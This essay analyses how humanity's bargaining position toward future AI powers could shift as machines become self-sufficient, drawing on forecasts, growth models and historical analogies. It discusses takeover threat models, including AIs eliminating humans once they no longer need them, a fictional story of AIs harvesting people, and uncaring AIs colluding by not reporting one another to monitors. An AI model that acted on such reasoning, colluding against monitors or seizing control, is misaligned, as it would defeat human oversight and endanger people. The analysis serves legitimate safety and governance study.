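Even where each protection works, it would be a mistake to treat them as independent. Suppose leverage, exit and usefulness each have a 50 per cent chance of failing by some date. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 12.5 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that machines will have learned to maintain themselves by then. Each protection has a 95 per cent chance of failing if they have, and a 20 per cent chance if they haven't. The overall chance that any given protection fails is still 50 per cent, but the chance of losing all three is now about 35 per cent, because the same event usually causes all the failures.

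If robots could run and repair power stations, human operators would no longer be useful, and they could no longer threaten to cut the power. A rival AI with the same robots would have no reason to take the operators in. An AI would also lose less by killing everyone, because it would still have electricity.

Some of these losses may begin before the robots arrive. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills they think machines will soon have. If young people stop training as grid engineers because they expect robots to do the job in ten years, the grid may depend on AI in five. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to spread from one part of society to another. Companies that replace their workers can spend some of the profits lobbying against limits on automation. Governments might try to protect people's incomes, but AI could also help them predict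 and stop protests, so citizens would have less influence over government.

The connection can also help humans. As long as AIs need human engineers to make advanced chips, those engineers can refuse to work, and the AIs would lose a great deal by killing them.

Norms and concern for people depend less directly on what machines can do. An AI that sincerely respects human property might keep respecting it after it no longer needs human workers, so a sincerely held norm comes closest to being a separate safeguard.

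### Humans in late 2026

At present the test stops at the question about attack. In a January 2026 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Cotra writes that AIs clearly can't do this today, so an AI that destroyed humanity now would destroy itself too.

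Humans are therefore still the great powers, divided into states and companies, and AIs are their property. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs would do better to coexist with people anyway, because trying to replace human society could disrupt the factories and power systems that AIs need. This is a good argument today, but it concerns the risks of the changeover, which an AI could reduce by waiting until it had its own robots.

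Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for important physical work. Humans would then be a subject labour force, and how the AIs treated them would depend partly on whose work they needed.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss an economy in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people do. He guesses that it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be at each mine and telephone pole to do the small part of the job that robots can't. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough.

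Workers who only follow instructions through earpieces would have very little to bargain with because, unlike experienced chip engineers, they are easy to replace. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get the same help from any of several groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had by refusing. In an example that Mohseni computes, a small group that controls something the AI depends on, such as computing, stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI cares nothing for it. Well before that point, everyone else needs the AI to care a good deal about them, a difference that a single answer for all of humanity can hide.

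### When machines maintain themselves

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, and his median estimate is fifty years. The test will produce very different results once that happens.

People could no longer threaten the supply of electricity or chips. They might still have missiles, unless they had handed those to AIs as well. But an AI with many sites and its own repair crews could survive a good deal of bombing, so deterrence would probably fail.

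Rival AIs would have little reason to compete for people. In Mohseni's model, competing AIs never offer people more than their cooperation adds to output. If it adds 6 per cent, even a hundred bidders will pay at most 6 per cent, and if it adds nothing, they will pay nothing. A rival might still protect humans to keep another AI from taking their land, or because it cared about them. Otherwise their safety would depend on rules that still covered human owners, or on someone valuing their survival more than it cost. Rivalry could then do more harm than good by making it more expensive to spare anyone.

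*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which two AI systems jointly announce that they are the new government and win a world war with the help of the humans who accept them. The survivors live pleasant, entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AIs whose job is to keep them calm. Once the economy no longer needs people, the AIs harvest living things, including humans, as fuel and building material. The two AIs rule together, so humans have no rival to turn to, and neither AI values human survival. Though invented, the story shows why comfort is a poor guide to a people's position, since people an AI needs might live as well as people it values until the need ended.

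### Whether any political analogy fits

All these comparisons may be misleading. No empire could copy its soldiers or think thousands of times faster than its subjects, and no colonised people built its own colonisers. Kulveit and colleagues describe another difference. Even the cruellest societies in history relied on people, so those that couldn't meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A society run by machines might not collapse for that reason. We therefore can't use the past to estimate how often people would survive under AIs, or how long a bad regime would last.

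An AI that needs more workers can run more copies of itself, so human labour is less valuable to it than it was to any empire. Copies of one model may also bargain as one party, so there may be fewer real rivals than there are AI systems.

Speed gives an AI an advantage in bargaining. Suppose people need 10 per cent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, but will keep working for 4 per cent. If breaking off negotiations would leave them with even less, an AI with enough bargaining power can limit them to 4 per cent. In Mohseni's model, this is true even if the AI needs them.

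These differences change the answers to the four questions, but the questions still apply, even where there is no politics. Horses couldn't fight people or turn to another species, so once machines had replaced them, their numbers depended on how many people liked keeping them. Mohseni gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which began as separate organisms and now do essential work for their hosts. *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do that work and then lost its mitochondria.

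The objection therefore doesn't rule out considering the weaker party's ability to hinder the stronger one, its usefulness, or what the stronger party would give up by eliminating or keeping it. These features matter whenever the stronger party pursues goals that the weaker one affects.

Recognition and shared norms are harder to carry over. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing AIs to an invasive species. A predator needs some of its prey to survive, but an invader may take over the native species' whole way of life, and developers design AIs to do what people do. The comparison works well for usefulness. But invasive species don't make laws or own property, so it can't help with recognition and shared norms, which would matter most once humans could neither fight nor do useful work. Political history can, although everyone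 in it was human, and some of the ways outsiders won recognition may be closed to humans among AIs.

The difference that most favours humans is that they make the AIs. A colonised people could rarely choose what its colonisers valued, whereas developers can try to train an AI to respect people, and can retire it if it doesn't. Mohseni treats retiring an AI as a kind of punishment and works out when punishment is strong enough for AIs that care about humans to win out. Suppose these AIs leave humans 10 per cent of their resources, while other AIs leave them nothing and so grow faster. If monitors catch 80 per cent of the uncaring AIs and take half of what each one has, an uncaring AI loses 40 per cent on average, and the caring ones win out. But if the monitors are drawn from the same AIs, and the uncaring ones don't report one another, this works only while fewer than three-quarters of the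 AIs are uncaring, and above that share the uncaring ones take over.

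## Developments that would move humanity from one position to another

In late 2026, people own the AIs, and human crews still run the power grids and chip plants. Most of the large changes AI could bring would weaken humanity's position. The table lists eight developments, several of which could happen at once, and gives a sign that each is under way and something that could undo it.

| Development | Features it changes | Position it pushes humans toward | Observable sign | What would reverse it |
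|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines build and repair their own supply chain | Usefulness, capacity to impose costs and cost of elimination all fall | Displaced people, or protected reserve if someone values them | AIs need fewer people, with less skill, to keep running | A step in the chain that machines can't do, or that people keep under guard |
| Human labour loses its value while property law holds | Usefulness falls; recognition and norms stay | Propertied class without force | Little tax comes from wages, but people still win lawsuits against AI-run firms | New work that AIs themselves need from people |
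| Humans keep control of energy, chips and weapons | Capacity to impose costs stays high | Recognised small state or great power | Crews can shut down a data centre or run a grid without AI help | Governments hand these systems to AIs to keep up with rivals |
| One AI power pulls ahead | Rivalry falls, and the exit option goes with it | Protectorate or worse | One power builds most of the new chips and robots | Theft, leaks or a coalition against the leader |
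| AI powers fight openly | Rivalry and the cost of keeping rise | Buffer state | Powers occupy or sabotage civilian power stations | A truce that covers human property |
| AIs make reliable agreements that leave humans out | Rivalry and the cost of elimination fall | Displaced people | AIs with different owners settle disputes without human courts | A power that insists on including humans |
| AIs hold human norms | Norms strengthen, and recognition may too | Recognised small state or protected reserve | AIs leave property alone when they could take it unseen, and so do their successors | Later training that rewards results over restraint |
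| Industry expands into space | The cost of keeping falls if there is no hurry and rises in a race | Protected reserve or displaced people | Machines off the Earth make their own spare parts | Space industry that goes on needing supplies from Earth |

### How fast machine industry could grow

A country that doubled its factories next year would lack the workers to staff the new ones. If robots could do the work, factories could make the robots they need, and growth would depend on how quickly machines can make more machines.

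In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots replaced workers. The estimate draws on US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Steelworks need electricity, power stations need steel, and both need machine tools. Binder applies John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand, and finds that with American production methods from 2017, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if the time needed to put up buildings is included. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, but a machine economy could put nearly everything into growth.

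Robots would add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

The early years would be slower, because the world has few such robots and few of the tools for making them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. If the builders avoided fossil fuels, later doublings would take closer to two years than one.

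Other estimates are faster. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, an older post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the economy might double every month or so, because factories can already double physical capital within weeks or months. Binder's figure is slower, probably because it covers the whole chain behind the factory, including slow parts such as power stations. In the conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. They expect AIs to direct human workers first, then build factories that can copy themselves, and finally manufacture with atomic precision.

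*The industrial explosion*, an analysis from 2025, concludes that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doublings take a year each, and the growth rate doubles after every n of them, all later growth fits into

n + n/2 + n/4 + … = 2n years.

That would be two years if n is 1 and ten if n is 5, provided nothing else got in the way, though energy probably would. One reader objected that a factory running on solar panels can't copy itself faster than the panels supply the energy for the copy. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, even an economy that spent all its energy on new panels would need about eight months to double.

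People's bargaining position depends more on when machines can do without them than on whether the machine sector doubles every month or every year. The doubling time makes little difference because, even at one doubling a year, a machine sector that began at a hundredth of the size of the human economy would overtake it in seven years if the human economy stood still. In a conversation with Lee, Cotra calls full self-sufficiency a late milestone and suggests tracking weaker ones, such as how many people a given population of AIs needs and how much those people must know. With these measures, people could see that they were losing leverage years before machines could manage alone.

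### When it might start

Binder assumes AI will be able to do all the mental work people do, but doesn't predict when. Two forecasting groups gave very different predictions in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are forecasters with strong records. Respondents predicted when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, an AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

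Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, expects something similar much sooner. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Their forecasts gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

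Part of the gap arises because the forecasters answered different questions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while the Institute's panel had to allow for a deliberate slowdown. Wording alone can also make a large difference. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in late 2024 gave 2042 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

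But the two groups also disagree about the evidence. The AI Futures Project changed its dates mainly because of a METR report from early November, which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Before the report appeared, the chance of so large a speed-up from AI by that month was less than 4 per cent under the project's most aggressive model. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence before publication. Almost no outsider can therefore check the data behind this large change of mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He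 also thinks much of the alarm came from people who should have changed their minds months earlier.

The Institute's survey closed in May, before any of this, and its panel had already been too cautious on one question. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. This record is evidence against 2050 but only weak evidence for 2027, because underestimating progress by a year or two doesn't imply an error of twenty years.

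Both groups were forecasting the automation of office work. If AI could automate all of it by the end of 2027, and Binder's build-out began at once, electricity generation would have doubled by the end of 2031 and doubled again by the end of 2033. If AI reached that point in 2050 instead, the second doubling would come in 2056. Either way, there could be several years in which AIs reason better than people but still need them to lay cables and repair pumps.

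### When work loses its value but property law holds

Wages might rise shortly before human labour loses its value. Binder expects investors in the early years to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Goods would become more expensive, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted. A shortage of electricians would therefore be poor evidence that people were safe. If machines could do all but one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and everyone who had lost another job could compete for the remaining tasks.

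People might keep some jobs, such as Binder's examples of babysitting and singing, because customers prefer a human. Such work could support many families, but the customers would be other people, so a strike by these workers would not affect an AI power.

Owners would be in a better position than workers. Binder reckons that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After ten yearly doublings, output would be about 1,000 times today's, so humans who kept 1 per cent of it would have roughly enough. Tax and court records would show whether they were keeping it. If governments raised little from wages, but a pensioner could still sue an AI-run company and collect the money, humans would be a propertied class without force. If the pensioner won but the company didn't pay, humans would be close to a displaced people.

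### Keeping control of energy, chips and weapons

A law that puts humans in charge of the grid gives them little control if no human can run the grid without AI. A government could test this by having engineers run a regional grid for a week without AI, or cut the power to a large data centre at an hour's notice. These drills would also keep the engineers in practice.

Competition, however, pushes governments to automate their militaries. Binder points out that a country with an automated arms industry needs no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers, so a small country with one could have more firepower than a much larger country without one. A government that insists on human crews may end up with fewer drones than its neighbours.

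Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in developing the most advanced AI, ideally followed by an international agreement. Binder doubts that anyone could permanently stop an industrial explosion. If one American state banned robots, a neighbouring state would take the factories. If the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would also have to prevent every other country from going ahead. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, also describes restraining growth as unstable under competition.

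Binder is asking whether the explosion would happen at all, and he calls a delay of a few years "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AI of this kind will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But for people who want to settle their legal position while AIs still need them, a few years could be most of the time they have to do it.

### One AI power pulling ahead

Fast growth makes a balance of power easier to upset. Suppose again that three powers have 40, 35 and 25 units of strength, and that the strongest automates its industry first and starts doubling its strength every year while the other two stay the same. After about seven months it is stronger than the other two together. After two years it has 160 units against their 60, and if all three then grow at the same rate, the others never catch up.

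The example treats factories as equivalent to armies, but the weaker powers might attack before the factories had produced any weapons. They would have to decide within months, though, when the leader had only built factories.

The country that leads in AI may not lead in industry. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and whether an authoritarian country might lose the race to build the AI but still lead in building factories. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones on a broad index of capabilities, though they suspected that the real gap was larger. Theft can also quickly erase a lead in software. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps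 the model itself. That would preserve some balance between the two countries, but both would then have an AI that neither might be able to control.

Humanity remains a protectorate only while the leading power has rivals. That power benefits from defending the humans on its side because their land and loyalty would otherwise go to a rival. Once the rivals are gone, it has no further use for the arrangement, and humans become a protected reserve or a displaced people, depending on what it wants.

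### The case for a single power

Some people think humans would nevertheless be safer with one power than with several. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues for a superintelligence that obeys one person or a small group. Russian nobles squeezed their serfs mainly for money, and Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Many of the worst famines under dictators came from incompetence and from officials who told their superiors what they wanted to hear. The paper argues that a ruler whose AI could supply anything, and would tell the truth when asked, would have none of these reasons to hurt anyone. Making everyone rich would take almost nothing from such a ruler's own wealth.

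The essay also argues that people become better when their power is secure. Fear of coups brought out the worst in past rulers, but someone who could never lose power would have centuries to listen to critics and reconsider. The essay estimates a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a horrible one.

Its argument against rivalry is that if many people owned AIs that could invent new weapons and build stronger AIs, everyone else would need a defence against each weapon before someone used it. The alternative would be to monitor every workshop and data centre in the world, but whoever did this would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI around was meant to prevent.

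More owners also mean more chances to build an AI that escapes control. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten will is about 40 per cent. Ten projects are therefore more dangerous than one if a single escaped AI is enough to ruin everyone. They would be safer than one if the other nine AIs could contain it, which is close to what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope. The disagreement is largely about whether future weapons will make attack or defence easier.

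One commenter was not reassured by the account of rulers' motives, arguing that someone who would torture people for a small profit is evil even if he takes no pleasure in it and would stop once it became unprofitable. The reply was that profit would no longer be a motive, since a ruler with the only superintelligence could outproduce everyone else to any degree. That may be true of goods such as rubber and grain, but obedience and admiration stay scarce however much a ruler owns, because they have to come from other people. The essay itself lists a wish for adulation among the dangers and concedes that competition for power favours bad people.

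The evidence is thin on both sides. No ruler has ever been secure in the sense the argument needs, and the essay's account of Russian serfdom comes entirely from asking two AI models. The 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good outcome applies only if the AI does what its owner wants. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, the chance of a good outcome falls to 45 to 50 per cent, leaving aside any misaligned AI that happened to treat people well. The essay presents concentration as the least bad practical choice and says that slowing down or pausing would be better.

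If it worked, everyone except the owner would live in something like a protected reserve. They might live very well, but they would have no other power to turn to and no way to remove a ruler who got worse with age.

### War and agreement among the powers

Binder's figures show how far a power could fall behind in a long rivalry by supporting people. An economy that reinvests everything doubles about once a year, while one that gives half its output to people doubles every 20 months. After five years the first has grown 32-fold and the second eightfold, so the power that gave half its output to people would be a quarter of the size of a rival that started at the same size and reinvested everything. If a power gave people only 1 per cent of its output and its growth slowed in proportion, it would fall behind by about 3 per cent.

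A small reserve might therefore survive a cold war between AIs, though a rich and populous human society might not. Open war is more dangerous, because 3 per cent could then decide who wins. Humans would resemble a buffer state whose power stations both sides wanted to use, or at least deny to the enemy. According to the essay on concentrated power, the threat of mutual destruction might keep the peace for a while, but that peace probably would not last once AIs could invent new weapons and tactics.

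A truce among AIs would help humans only if it covered them. AIs that agreed to recognise one another's claims to power stations would also have to decide whether to recognise people's claims or divide those stations among themselves. The early signs could be ordinary business decisions. Companies might let their AIs settle a contract dispute between themselves because it is quicker than going to court, then stop keeping records that a person could read. Nobody would have decided to exclude humans, but AIs could later divide land in the same way, without people taking part or being able to read the terms.

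Humans could also be full parties to the verification that such agreements need. The essay suggests that AIs that no single owner controls, and whose workings anyone could check, might inspect laboratories for forbidden weapons and reveal only whether they had found any. Nobody has shown that such a system would work, and it would have to exist before the AIs had a private one they preferred.

### AIs that hold human norms

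AIs that keep the norms people taught them could leave humans in either of two positions, depending on what those norms are. If they include respect for self-government, the AIs will let a city make decisions the AIs consider foolish, and humans will be like citizens of a recognised small state. If the norms concern only people's health and comfort, the AIs will overrule the city whenever they know better, and humans will be like inhabitants of a protected reserve.

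Humanity could go from being like a small state to being like a reserve without the AI ever breaking a rule. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes a debate in late 2026 about what people should do with a superintelligence that really was on their side. Many participants didn't want to hand the future over to it, but many also realised that strong forces would push towards a handover anyway, because the known alternatives all looked worse in some way.

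Suppose a city lets an AI draw up its budget because the AI makes fewer mistakes. After twenty years the council still has the legal right to take the job back, but nobody on its staff has ever drawn up a budget. An AI that valued human self-government would have to hand some decisions back while people could still make them, and accept worse budgets. We could tell which of the two positions people were in by how often AIs handed decisions back and how often people overruled an AI and got their way.

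### Expansion into space

If machine industry grew quickly, it would soon begin to damage the Earth. If humanity's energy use doubled every year and the energy came from nuclear or fossil fuel, after six years the waste heat alone would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide people have added so far. After ten years there would be sixteen times as much waste heat. AI powers would soon want to build elsewhere, if only because their machines also need cooling.

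A power with no rivals would lose almost nothing by accepting Christiano's month of delay to move its industry into space and leave the Earth to its inhabitants. In a race, the same delay would matter far more. If two powers head for the asteroids and each doubles its industry every year after arriving, the one that leaves a month late to spare the Earth will always be about 6 per cent smaller. That is billions of times the loss to a power on its own, and might be enough to lose a war. Each would therefore have a reason to strip whatever part of the Earth helped it to launch first. They could avoid this by agreeing on shares of space in advance, but nobody has a recognised share to trade, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory there.

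Expansion into space would also weaken human deterrence, because missiles that can destroy every data centre on Earth would do little to an AI with copies near Mercury. Since people would pose less of a threat to it, the AI would have one less reason to attack them. But this depends on the AI's industry in space being able to repair itself. Until it can, the machines there need spare parts from Earth, and whoever controls the launch sites can cut off the supply.

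### Why the order matters

The same developments can leave people in different positions depending on which comes first. Suppose that if people stopped working, AIs would lose 60 per cent of their output today but only 1 per cent in ten years.

Humanity could move from being a great power to being a propertied class without force if people bargained for property rights while their work was still worth a great deal. They might obtain a tenth of the shares in all machine industry, held on the same register and under the same courts as the AIs' own shares. Ten years later, people's work might add only 1 per cent to output. The AIs could then gain 10 per cent of output by cancelling the human shares, but they would lose that 1 per cent. They would also be tampering with a register on which all their own claims depend, and some of them would start to wonder whether their shares were next. If that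 would lose them more than another 9 per cent, they would leave the human shares alone, and people would probably be very rich.

Humans may lose their economic usefulness before they secure a share of output. They put off asking for one, perhaps because wages are high and nothing seems urgent. By the time they ask, the AIs would lose only 1 per cent of output by refusing, so they will offer at most that much, plus whatever they would give up to avoid a fight. By then the AIs also have their own register, which lists no humans, and they can keep it that way without effort. Humans become a protected reserve if someone values them, or a displaced people if nobody does.

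The result of the first sequence depends entirely on how hard the register is to change. If the AIs could remove the human shares at a loss of 2 per cent instead of 9, they would gain 10 and lose 3, so they would do it. Early rights would then have given people only ten comfortable years. Rights that the AIs also rely on every day are more likely to last than a separate treaty about humans, which the AIs could cancel without affecting anything else.

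If AI masters office work several years before robots master repairs, human labour will still be worth something when AIs have become better negotiators and lawyers than people. Terms that look generous may then contain flaws that no human notices, so people would do better to settle the main points while human lawyers can still understand the contract.

### Whether an early agreement would bind later AIs

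Companies replace their models every few months. If humans made an agreement with the AIs of 2027, those AIs might be out of use by 2029, and their stronger successors would not have agreed to it.

Property law offers a partial answer to this problem. Some promises about land bind later owners, so a neighbour's right of way survives a sale. An agreement with AIs could attach to data centres and power stations in the same way, so that an AI that took over a power station would also take on the duty to supply the town beside it. Each new AI would be bound without having to make its own promise, though someone would still have to enforce the duty.

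An older AI might also build the promise into its successor, if it helped design the successor and wanted the promise kept. It would then face its own version of the alignment problem, and might do no better than people have.

AIs might have a selfish reason to keep a custom of honouring old agreements, because each will eventually be the weaker party. Suppose keeping its agreement with humans leaves an AI 2 units worse off, and similar treatment from its own successor would be worth 10 units. The AI gains by keeping the agreement if doing so raises the chance of that treatment by more than 20 percentage points. Keeping the agreement can have this effect only if successors look at how the AI behaved and care about the precedent. An AI that expects to control its successors, or to have none, lacks this reason.

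The Treaty of Waitangi suggests how long the gap between a promise and its effect can be. When more than 500 Māori chiefs signed it with Britain in 1840, Māori outnumbered the settlers in New Zealand by about forty to one, and the treaty guaranteed them their lands. Within twenty years the settlers were the majority. They fought wars for land in the 1860s and confiscated large areas, and in 1877 the country's chief justice called the treaty "a simple nullity". It had protected Māori for about as long as they could protect themselves. But in 1975 Parliament set up a tribunal to hear claims under the treaty, and ten years later let it consider claims going back to 1840. Governments have since returned some land and paid compensation, although far less than Māori lost. The chiefs' descendants were still there to bring the claims, and enough of the settlers' descendants had come to think the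 promise should count.
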